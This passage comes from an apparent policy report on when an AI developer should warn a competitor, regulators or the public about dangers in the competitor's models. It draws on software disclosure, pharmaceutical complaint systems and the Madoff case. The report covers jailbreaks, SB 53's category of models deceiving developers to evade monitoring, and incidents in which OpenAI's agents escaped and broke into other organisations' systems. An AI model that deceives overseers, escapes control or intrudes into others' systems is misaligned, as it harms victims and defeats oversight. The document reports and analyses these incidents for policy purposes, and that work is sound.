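| Government report | 33% | The same test on its own and other rivals' models, a specialist's view of the harm, and a list of what it could not check |
| Public accusation | 80% | Confirmation by an outside group, and the competitor's answer to the specific claim |

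These percentages are illustrations, and the right ones depend heavily on the stakes. Suppose a real danger could kill thousands of people, and reporting it to officials would prevent 99 times as much harm as a false alarm would cause. A 1% chance that the danger is real then justifies a report. The developer should tell officials that the chance is 1% and not overstate the evidence.

The developer should also apply the standard to each claim separately. For example, it may be 99% sure that the competitor's model produced a dangerous answer, 60% sure that the model's safeguards are weaker than those of other companies, and 30% sure that the model adds to total risk. In that case, it could warn the competitor about all three but publicly state only the first.

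A developer will rarely have enough evidence to publicly accuse a competitor over loss of control, because the competitor holds the decisive evidence. An incident like OpenAI's in July can still justify asking the competitor detailed questions, or asking officials with access to investigate. The developer could also send its evidence to an outside evaluator that already works with the competitor. Apollo Research, a safety lab, worked with OpenAI in this way when it helped design OpenAI's scheming tests.

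## Should it warn the competitor privately first?

The developer should usually warn the competitor privately first, provided the warning includes a deadline. A private warning needs the least evidence and goes straight to the company that can fix the system. However, the competitor may ignore it, and the danger would continue while the developer waits.

### How security researchers warn software companies

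Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software usually follows a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, gives the organisation a fixed time to repair it, and publishes the details afterwards. This lets the organisation protect its users before attackers learn of the flaw, while the deadline keeps it from leaving the flaw open indefinitely.

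Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, does this with the products of Google's competitors. It works as follows:

1. The team sends the vendor a detailed technical description. Google Project Zero (2019) includes a standard notice in each report that the details will become public after 90 days if there is no fix.
2. Within about a week, the team publicly names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) introduced this step as a trial.
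3. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it.
4. If there is no fix after 90 days, the team publishes the details. A vendor that needs up to 14 more days can ask for a grace period, and the details then come out on day 120.

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has until 30 May to fix a flaw reported on 1 March. If the vendor releases a fix on 10 April, Project Zero publishes the details on 10 May. The vendor gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

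MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that Google published flaws in the products of two rivals, Apple and Microsoft, after they missed the 90-day deadline. Microsoft had asked Google to hold one flaw back for two more days, until a scheduled update, and complained that the refusal felt like a "gotcha". Google added the grace period soon afterwards.

By the time Google revised the policy in 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of reported flaws within 90 days, according to Google figures quoted by Security Magazine. Some would have done so without a deadline, but Google had shown that it would publish. Google also holds its own products to the same deadline, which makes it harder for a rival to argue that Google picked a date to hurt it.

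### What carries over to AI models

An AI company can often fix a model faster than a vendor can fix ordinary software. Fable 5 was back with a fix in under three weeks, so 90 days is probably too long for a model that runs on the company's own servers. The extra 30 days also serve little purpose for such a model, because users have nothing to install.

A jailbreak may have no complete fix. A software patch can remove a particular bug, but a new classifier only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can keep rewording the request. Under Project Zero's 2020 rules, a vendor whose fix is incomplete gets no new deadline. The team adds the details to the existing report, which may already be public. If developers treated jailbreaks this way, they would publish techniques that still worked.

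The developer should agree with the competitor in advance on what counts as fixed. They might require that the reported technique and its variations succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. About 300 independent attempts with no successes would support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

The rules for publication should also differ from those for software flaws. The details of a software flaw help other defenders find similar ones, but a prompt that extracts instructions for a biological weapon mostly helps attackers. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, which would remain vulnerable after the competitor fixed its own. A better approach is to publish a notice like the one Project Zero publishes in the first week, with an added severity rating and without the prompts. For the most dangerous flaws, even that notice should wait until there is a fix, because attackers could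 learn from it which model to try.

Some dangers can't be fixed with a patch. A competitor that runs its agents without adequate monitoring, for example, has to change how it works. It may sincerely believe that its monitoring is good enough, and a deadline for a patch wouldn't settle that disagreement about standards.

### How British drug companies settle complaints about each other

British drug companies have a procedure for such disagreements. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority rules on complaints under the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's code, which mainly covers how companies promote prescription medicines. A government regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, oversees the safety of the medicines themselves.

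Under the PMCPA's *5 Actions on Complaints*, a company that wants to complain about a rival must first tell the rival that it intends to complain and offer talks at a senior level. The PMCPA accepts the complaint only if the rival refuses or the talks fail.

PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue* recommends a telephone call first, then a letter listing the clauses at issue. The rival normally has ten working days to reply, or less if public health or safety is involved. It can agree to change its conduct without admitting a breach. If the talks fail, the complaining company's chief executive must sign or authorise the formal complaint, which can't raise clauses that the companies haven't discussed.

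A panel then decides the case using evidence from both sides, and the complainant must show that a breach is more likely than not. Either side can appeal. According to PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, the authority publishes a report of every completed case, and a company in breach must promise in writing to stop. In 2025 an ABPI member company paid £5,000 for each matter it lost, or £13,000 after an unsuccessful appeal. Companies that bring unsuccessful complaints also pay, which discourages them from using the system to harass a rival.

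Companies rarely complain to the PMCPA about each other. It received 262 complaints in 2025, and 100 went forward as cases. Nine of those cases came from other companies, up from five in 2024 and two in 2023. These figures leave out disputes that companies settled privately, so they don't show how often the private stage works.

The formal stage is slow. Fell's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives an average of about 52 weeks for complaints received in 2024. For complaints received in 2025, the average was 34 weeks by the end of June 2026, but this covers only the 77 completed cases and will probably rise as the slower ones finish.

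A dispute between Pfizer and Sanofi shows how the private stage can go wrong. In October 2024 the *Observer* published an interview in which a senior leader of the drug company Sanofi promoted Beyfortus, its medicine to protect babies against the respiratory virus RSV. The executive suggested that the British government had chosen Pfizer's vaccine for financial reasons and that Beyfortus was clinically better, although no study had compared the two. Pfizer feared that the claims would undermine confidence in the national vaccination programme.

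Pfizer contacted Sanofi that month. The PMCPA's *CASE/0518/03/25 Pfizer v Sanofi* records that Pfizer asked for a published correction and Sanofi offered a letter that Pfizer thought played down the problem. Two more articles with similar claims appeared in February 2025, while the companies were still talking. Pfizer then complained and asked for an urgent review, but the PMCPA left the newer articles out of the case because they did not yet meet the conditions for an intercompany complaint.

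On 2 February 2026, almost 16 months after the interview, the PMCPA announced that Sanofi had broken the code. A separate case covered the later articles and ended in a public reprimand that July. In PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Sanofi*, the appeal board also criticised Sanofi for not giving Pfizer full information in the private talks. The system eventually punished bad faith, but it didn't stop Sanofi from repeating the claims during the talks.

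Some disputes continue after the panel has ruled. The drug company Pharmacosmos has complained about its competitor Vifor since around 2011, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve, and in 2016 the panel found that Vifor had disparaged a rival iron treatment. In January 2024 Britain's competition authority began investigating whether Vifor had made misleading claims about that treatment's safety (CMA, *Investigation into suspected anti-competitive conduct by Vifor Pharma*). Companies can also leave the system while a complaint is pending. In August 2026 PMCPA (2026) proposed keeping them liable for complaints received before they left.

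AI companies have neither a common code nor a panel. A developer could still copy the private stage by citing the competitor's own safety framework, naming the commitment it believes the competitor has broken, and asking a senior manager to reply within ten working days. It could also ask the competitor to suspend the disputed conduct during the talks, which would address the weakness the Sanofi case exposed.

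### Private objections to He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about the plan beforehand.

In February 2018, Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford University, heard of He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies and told him it was irresponsible. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, had heard of the plan in 2016. Quake objected at first, then urged him to get ethical approval and proper consent from the parents. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that Mello warned of the risk to the child's health and asked not to be told more. Mello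 remained an adviser until December.

None of the three took the matter to the Chinese authorities before the announcement. They attached no deadline or consequence to their objections, so He Jiankui could carry on. Advice to get ethical approval also depended on his honesty, and investigators in Guangdong province found in January 2019 that the ethics documents were forged. A Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison that December.

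The Chinese investigation focused on the people who carried out the experiment. Stanford reviewed its own staff's conduct and cleared Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut in April 2019. It found that they had not taken part in the research and had told He Jiankui of their serious concerns, so by its standard a private objection was enough.

Later proposals focused on giving scientists somewhere to report. In 2020 an international commission set up by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society recommended a mechanism that would receive concerns about heritable gene editing, pass them to national authorities and disclose them publicly. A World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential reporting system in 2021. Both would make reporting easier but would not require scientists to report such experiments if they knew of them.

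These scientists were mentors and colleagues, and a commercial rival would feel less loyalty. But a rival can also say nothing more after one private warning, especially if it fears that a report would look self-interested. To guard against this, the developer can decide before sending the warning whom it will tell next and on what date.

### Existing channels between AI companies

The developer can always write to the competitor's security team. It may also be able to use an agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed the jailbreak rating system. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, but accounts conflict on whether Amazon warned Anthropic about the flaw in Fable 5 before Amazon's chief executive raised it with officials.

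Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* introduced the arrangement in March 2025. Companies that sign can share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- **Threats**, such as signs that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action by a model

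About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information under the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. The update does not give the number of warnings or an example of one that led a company to fix or withdraw a system. There is no public evidence of how well the agreement works when one member accuses another.

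It is also voluntary and, at the time of the update, included only Forum members, though the Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies. It focuses on threats to public safety and security, so a developer worried that a competitor's chatbot encourages suicidal users may have to contact the company directly. In a later brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information.

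The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 could eventually add a wider channel for warnings. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said the participants had committed to better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, as quoted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text, published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), is weaker. The signatories commit in general terms to early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

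The planned alerts would cover serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, and could pass between companies as well as to governments. An event like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would clearly qualify. But the declaration sets up no contact point, message format or deadline, so developers do not yet have a system they could use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but according to Stanciuc, Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

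### When to shorten or skip the private stage

The developer should shorten the private stage when the competitor's system is already harming people or soon will. If a fault seriously injures ten users a week, waiting ten working days means about 20 more injuries. The developer could instead ask the competitor to switch off the faulty feature within 24 hours, and alert officials at the same time. If attackers are already using a jailbreak but the damage so far is limited, Project Zero's seven-day deadline is a reasonable upper limit.

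Bad faith is a reason to end the talks early. Signs of it include withholding basic facts, repeating the conduct during the talks or breaking an earlier promise. The PMCPA doesn't require a company to offer talks when it alleges that a rival has broken a formal undertaking. Disagreement alone is not bad faith, and a competitor that argues a jailbreak is minor and offers test results to support this deserves an answer. If the developer has good evidence that the competitor would destroy records, it should skip the private warning, which would give the competitor time to do so.

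Private warnings also achieve less when the competitor has published its model's weights. The competitor can remove the files from its website and improve the next version, but it can't recall or repair copies already downloaded. The best time to warn it is before the release, for instance while the model is available only as a hosted preview. After the release, a day or two is enough for the competitor to take the files down. The developer should then warn those who can defend against misuse, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software or companies that make DNA to order. It should keep the jailbreak secret even after the deadline, because no fix will reach the downloaded copies.

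## Should it report the competitor to a government?

The developer should report the competitor to a government when the competitor refuses to fix a serious danger, or when people could be badly hurt before a private warning takes effect. Some officials can demand documents, inspect a model or take it off the market, which the developer cannot do. But no government has yet created a channel specifically for one AI company to report another, and existing channels for other kinds of reports leave out many of the dangers the developer is likely to find.

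### Where the developer can report

| Channel | Who may report | What the authority can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | AI developers and the public | Pass the report to other agencies; the Attorney General can seek fines | The law sets no deadline for a response |
| New York (RAISE Act) | AI developers and the public | Much the same, with higher fines for repeat violations | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
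| EU, complaint about a model | Companies that build products on the model | Demand documents, evaluate the model, fine its provider, order a recall | Still asking questions four months after the escape of OpenAI's agents |
| EU, complaint about an AI system | Any person or company | Investigate and fine | The relevant article sets no deadline |
| US federal officials | Anyone who can reach them | Unclear; they used export controls against Fable 5 | One day in the Fable 5 case |

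**California.** SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's Office of Emergency Services, links to a confidential portal for both developers and members of the public. The portal takes reports of "critical safety incidents". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

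- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

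Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. A developer that gets a competitor's model to explain how to make a biological weapon has found a risk, but not an incident. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have qualified as an incident either. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 comes closer. It caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to qualify as deception, and lawyers could dispute both whether it was deception and what the test was for.

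Under SB 53, the Office must review incident reports from large AI developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The law doesn't explicitly require a developer's report to concern its own model, so a developer covered by the law has a good argument that the Office must review its report about a rival. The Office can forward the report to the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but it has no power under the law to withdraw a model.

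California's Attorney General can sue a developer with annual revenue above $500 million for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own safety framework. A breach of the framework is often a better basis for a report than an incident, because the reporting developer can cite a published commitment and evidence of the breach without waiting for someone to be hurt. The public may never learn the result, because the state's records law exempts incident reports and, as Johnson (2025) notes, the summaries California publishes from 2027 will not name models.

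New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's SB 53, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also lets the public report incidents. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents involving their own models, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office can write additional rules, so it could create a form for warnings about other companies' models.

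The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems built on them, such as chatbots. Articles 53 to 55 cover the models and require providers of the most advanced ones to test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies complain about breaches of those articles, but only if they have built a system on the model in question. A developer could therefore use the channel if it sells, for example, a coding tool that runs on the competitor's model, but not if it uses only its own models.

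Any person or company can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about an AI system, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which cover general-purpose AI models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the tool applies to most products whose maker also built the underlying model, and to AI inside very large platforms and search engines. A developer could use it to allege that a competitor's chatbot illegally manipulates vulnerable users, but not that the competitor failed to test its model for loss of control. The authorities must take these complaints "into account", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, but that does not oblige them to investigate.

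Neither route is anonymous, and PPC Land reports that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself, so the developer should assume that the competitor will read whatever it submits. A third route is anonymous, but it is for individual insiders. A developer that doesn't qualify to complain about a model can still write informally to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, or to the independent experts on its Scientific Panel.

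According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), a formal alert from the panel can lead the Office to evaluate a model directly, including its source code. The Office can then require the provider to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve.

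The Office has moved steadily but slowly. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned AI companies that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" their models, as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

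*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's exemption for research might cover such testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed. These incidents had made headlines worldwide, and the Commission could easily take longer to handle a rival's report about a less visible danger, especially as the unit that oversees the most advanced models is small, according to Christoph.

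**The US federal government.** President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created two arrangements, neither meant for reports about competitors. Under one, a framework described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers voluntarily give the government access to their own most capable models for 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, and calls it voluntary "in name only".

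The other is a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported its launch in July and described it as a way for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* lists its tasks as coordinating the search for flaws, confirming them and prioritizing repairs.

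The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, deals with flaws in ordinary software. If a competitor's model finds a flaw that lets it into a hospital's record system, the developer can report the flaw. This may protect the hospital, but it does nothing about the model. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

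CAISI, the government's testing centre, is probably the best federal contact for a warning about the model itself. It has the expertise but cannot withdraw a product. Amazon instead went to senior officials, who responded very quickly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the resulting order because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

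Its legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit for blocking a model, and Just Security argues that a mandatory licensing system would need an existing or new statute to support it. A court could therefore overturn an order prompted by the developer's report, and the competitor could then resume selling the system without fixing it.

Channels for reporting catastrophic risk mostly don't cover accidents such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, is a better place to report them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions.

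The reporting duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for AI models cover only a company's own systems, so reporting a competitor is voluntary. Officials know that companies are more likely to do so when they have something to gain.

### Why the SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud

A competitor's report can fail even if it is correct and detailed. In 2000 Harry Markopolos worked at Rampart Investment Management, a Boston firm that competed with Bernard Madoff for investors. Rampart wanted to offer a similar fund, but when Markopolos tried to reproduce Madoff's returns, he concluded that they were impossible. He sent a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and sent further versions in 2001 and 2005.

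Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and limit the losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. Markopolos pointed out that this strategy should still lose money fairly often, yet Madoff reported almost no losing months. Madoff would also have needed more options than existed in the market. In his 2005 complaint, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud*, Markopolos listed about 30 warning signs. He wrote that Madoff might be trading illegally ahead of his customers' orders, but was much more likely running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

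Markopolos was right about the Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in December 2008. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), by SEC Inspector General H. David Kotz, examined what had gone wrong. The SEC's Boston office did not pursue Markopolos's first complaint, and the New York office turned down the second a day after receiving it. Boston staff took the third seriously and sent it to the New York office, which opened an investigation.

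The New York investigators had little relevant experience and doubted the complaint almost immediately. They discounted Markopolos because he was neither an insider nor one of Madoff's investors, and they turned down his offers of further evidence. They spent much of the investigation on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser. They caught him in lies but accepted his explanations.

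A simple check with an outside party would have exposed the fraud. The investigators asked another regulator whether Madoff had held any options on a particular date and learned that he had not, but they did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms he claimed to trade with but never sent it. They asked for his account number at the central depository for US shares but never called the depository. Madoff told Kotz that he had expected them to call and discover the fraud within days.

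The first page of the developer's report should describe a check that officials can do themselves, so that they don't have to trust the developer or follow a long technical argument. For example, officials could run 20 listed prompts on a named version of the model and have a virologist read the answers, or they could request the competitor's monitoring records for one specific day. The developer should send the report to people who can understand the result, even if a more senior official is easier to reach.

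### How drug companies use petitions against rivals

Officials also have good reason to be suspicious of competitors. In the United States, anyone can file a citizen petition asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take action on a medicine. Makers of brand-name drugs often use these petitions against cheaper generic versions, for example by arguing that the FDA should demand more tests before approving one. Even a petition that fails can be profitable, because the company keeps the market to itself while the FDA considers it.

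*Citizen Petitions: An Empirical Study* (Carrier and Wander, 2012) found that the FDA denied 81% of brand-name companies' petitions against generic drugs between 2001 and 2010. *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) examined petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could have delayed a generic. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92% of the total. An official who has seen nine in ten such complaints fail will be sceptical of the next one, even though a denied petition may have raised an honest scientific question.

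In February 2017 the FTC tried to punish an extreme case by suing Shire ViroPharma over Vancocin, a drug for a dangerous gut infection. According to the FTC, ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to delay generic versions. The FDA rejected the company's arguments and approved the generics in April 2012.

A federal court dismissed the FTC's case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. The FTC had relied on a law that lets it sue when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules, but ViroPharma had stopped petitioning almost five years before the lawsuit. The appeals court did not decide whether the petitions were a sham.

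Congress had already tried to make such petitions less profitable. Since 2007 the FDA has not been allowed to delay a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. It must also answer within a fixed time, now 150 days. The petitioner must certify that it has included the unfavourable information it knows of, and must disclose when it learned of the problem and who is paying for the petition. The 92% denial rate dates from after this reform, so certification did not stop weak petitions. The limit on delays probably matters more, because it reduces what a company can gain by filing.

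### How often would a competitor's report be right?

Suppose AI companies examine 1,000 of their rivals' systems, 100 of which are unsafe. The companies report 90% of the unsafe systems (90 reports) and mistakenly report 30% of the 900 safe ones (270 reports). Officials receive 360 reports, and only 25% of them are correct.

If the companies reported just 5% of the safe systems, officials would receive 135 reports. Of these, 45 would be false and the other 67% would be right. Finding more of the unsafe systems would help much less, because safe systems greatly outnumber unsafe ones in this example. If companies reported all 100 unsafe systems but still reported 30% of the safe ones, only 27% of the reports would be right.

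Several rules could lower that rate:

- **Independent confirmation.** Officials could require an outside evaluator to repeat the test before they accept a report. If the evaluator confirmed 90% of the correct reports and 10% of the false ones, 81 correct and 27 false reports would remain, so 75% would be right.
- **Full disclosure.** The developer could have to certify that it has included any evidence in the competitor's favour, and submit the results of the same test on its own models.
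- **Penalties.** Officials could fine companies for false reports. British drug companies already pay when their complaints about rivals fail.
- **No automatic restriction.** Officials could investigate a report without limiting sales in the meantime, except where the danger is immediate. A company would then gain little from a weak accusation.

Penalties are the riskiest of these. If heavy fines cut false reports to 45 but also deterred half of the correct ones, 45 correct reports would remain. Half of all reports would then be correct, up from a quarter, but officials would never hear about 55 of the 100 unsafe systems. Officials should therefore fine companies for lying or hiding evidence, but not for honest mistakes.

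Reporting seems to work best when an independent party confirms each report and no report automatically triggers a restriction. Confirmation removes most of the false reports, and the lack of an automatic restriction limits the damage from the rest. The California and EU channels don't require confirmation or a test of the reporting company's own models, but a developer can provide both voluntarily.

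Even a report with a 25% chance of being right can justify an investigation if the possible harm is great enough. But officials should check the report before they order a company to withdraw anything.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics make a broader version of the same complaint about AI companies that ask for regulation. Regulatory capture is when an industry, or some companies within it, gets the government to write or apply rules for its benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, partly because rules can keep new competitors out.

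In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Anthropic's account of a hacking campaign that had used its model. He argued that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released the weights of many of its models, so it also had an interest in the question.

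Amodei argued for stronger government powers in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares advanced AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Until recently he thought it was too early for binding rules, because legislators might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He now believes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that the danger from cyberattacks is real, and that biological risks may soon follow.

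His plan would require a qualified third party to test every model above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. He wants these powers confined to the four risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

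The critics have a point that a few large companies would strongly influence the tests in such a system, because they employ many of the people who know how to test these models. Those companies can also easily afford to take the tests. Companies that publish their weights might find it hardest to pass, because they cannot monitor users or withdraw access later.

But the computing threshold would exempt most small companies, and Anthropic's own models would face the same tests. Anthropic's motives also don't determine whether a particular model is dangerous. It is fairer to judge the plan by whether it would ever block a model from the company that proposed it. It could if officials have to test every comparable model against a published standard, but if they can choose which companies to test, the plan will favour those with friends in government.

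Fixed tests would also make reports about competitors less open to abuse. Well-connected and small companies alike would have to show that the competitor's model fails a published test.

### Competitors abroad and models with public weights

A government's power over a foreign competitor depends mostly on what the competitor does in that government's territory. The EU's rules for models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A successful complaint could remove a Chinese or American model from sale in Europe, but customers elsewhere would still have it. The definition of a developer in California's SB 53 doesn't mention location either, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

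In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its models and run them on their own computers. The order concerned privacy, but a safety order would not have stopped people from doing this either.

Even after a model's weights are public, officials can press websites to remove the files, ask cloud companies to stop offering the model and keep it out of government systems. They can also test it and publish the results. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Results like these help businesses choose a safer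 model, though attackers can also use them to decide which one to download.

The developer's report may do more good by helping potential victims prepare. Officials can reach far more hospitals, banks and power companies than the developer can, and can sometimes order them to fix vulnerable software. Officials can also ask DNA suppliers to check orders more carefully.

The developer could also report to the competitor's home government, which may be the only one able to stop the next release. But a foreign state could use a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw for its own attacks, so the developer should describe the danger and its severity but withhold the working technique. It should first check whether its own country's export rules allow it to share even that.

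## Should it warn the public?

A public warning can reach people who would not see a private message or confidential report, such as the competitor's users, customers and investors, and other companies whose systems may have the same fault. The developer should usually go public only after the competitor and officials have had a chance to act, but sooner if users need the information to protect themselves.

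### What publicity can achieve and what it can damage

A public warning helps users most when the danger is accidental, because they can stop using the faulty feature. Suppose a chatbot with 50 million users has a fault that seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year, or 500 people. If the warning reaches 40% of users and half of them stop using the feature, it prevents about 100 injuries a year. A fix would prevent all 500, but only the competitor can make one, while the developer can issue a warning by itself.

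Publicity can also cost the competitor money. Business customers can demand test results before renewing a contract, and investors can ask whether lawsuits are coming. Politicians who ignored a technical report may act once the story is in the news.

The harm from a public warning can spread as widely as its benefits. A description of the flaw that is detailed enough to convince sceptics may also show attackers how to exploit it. A competitor that learns of the flaw from a newspaper may pass the developer's later messages to its lawyers, and coordinated disclosure works only while the two companies are talking. A wrong accusation would also damage the developer's credibility.

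AI companies have a credibility problem when they warn the public about risks. Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic's publicity about AI risks was good for its business as well as for policy. When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had attacked another company, some readers called the admission a marketing stunt, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Readers who think a company would publicize its own failures for marketing will readily suspect it of exaggerating a competitor's.

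### Rival researchers criticise Grok 4

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, just after an earlier version of Grok had caused a scandal by praising Hitler. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments.

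Two researchers at rival companies criticised xAI on X. Boaz Barak, on leave from Harvard to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he had not wanted to comment because he worked at a competitor, but he called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of safety documentation "reckless", but conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems too.

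Both men posted under their own names, but the headline of Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* attributed the criticism to their employers. Whenever its staff comment on a rival, a developer should expect the comments to be attributed to the company.

Marks also claimed more than he could know. He wrote that other companies at least did something to assess safety before release and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Because xAI had published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had run tests.

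xAI then published a model card and a risk management framework, both dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the release. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named biology as the area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology, against 22% for human experts. xAI reported that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that the model answered no more than 1% of harmful requests even when testers used jailbreaks. The missing document therefore concerned a serious danger, and for six weeks xAI's customers had no published account of it.

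The criticism may have made xAI act sooner, but xAI was also under pressure from the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. xAI mentions its EU customers in the card.

Publishing documents did not settle whether xAI's safeguards were effective. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk. xAI has kept publishing documents, including its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), but FAR.AI could still jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply in July 2026. Public criticism seems more likely to get a company to publish a report than to build stronger protections.

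### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

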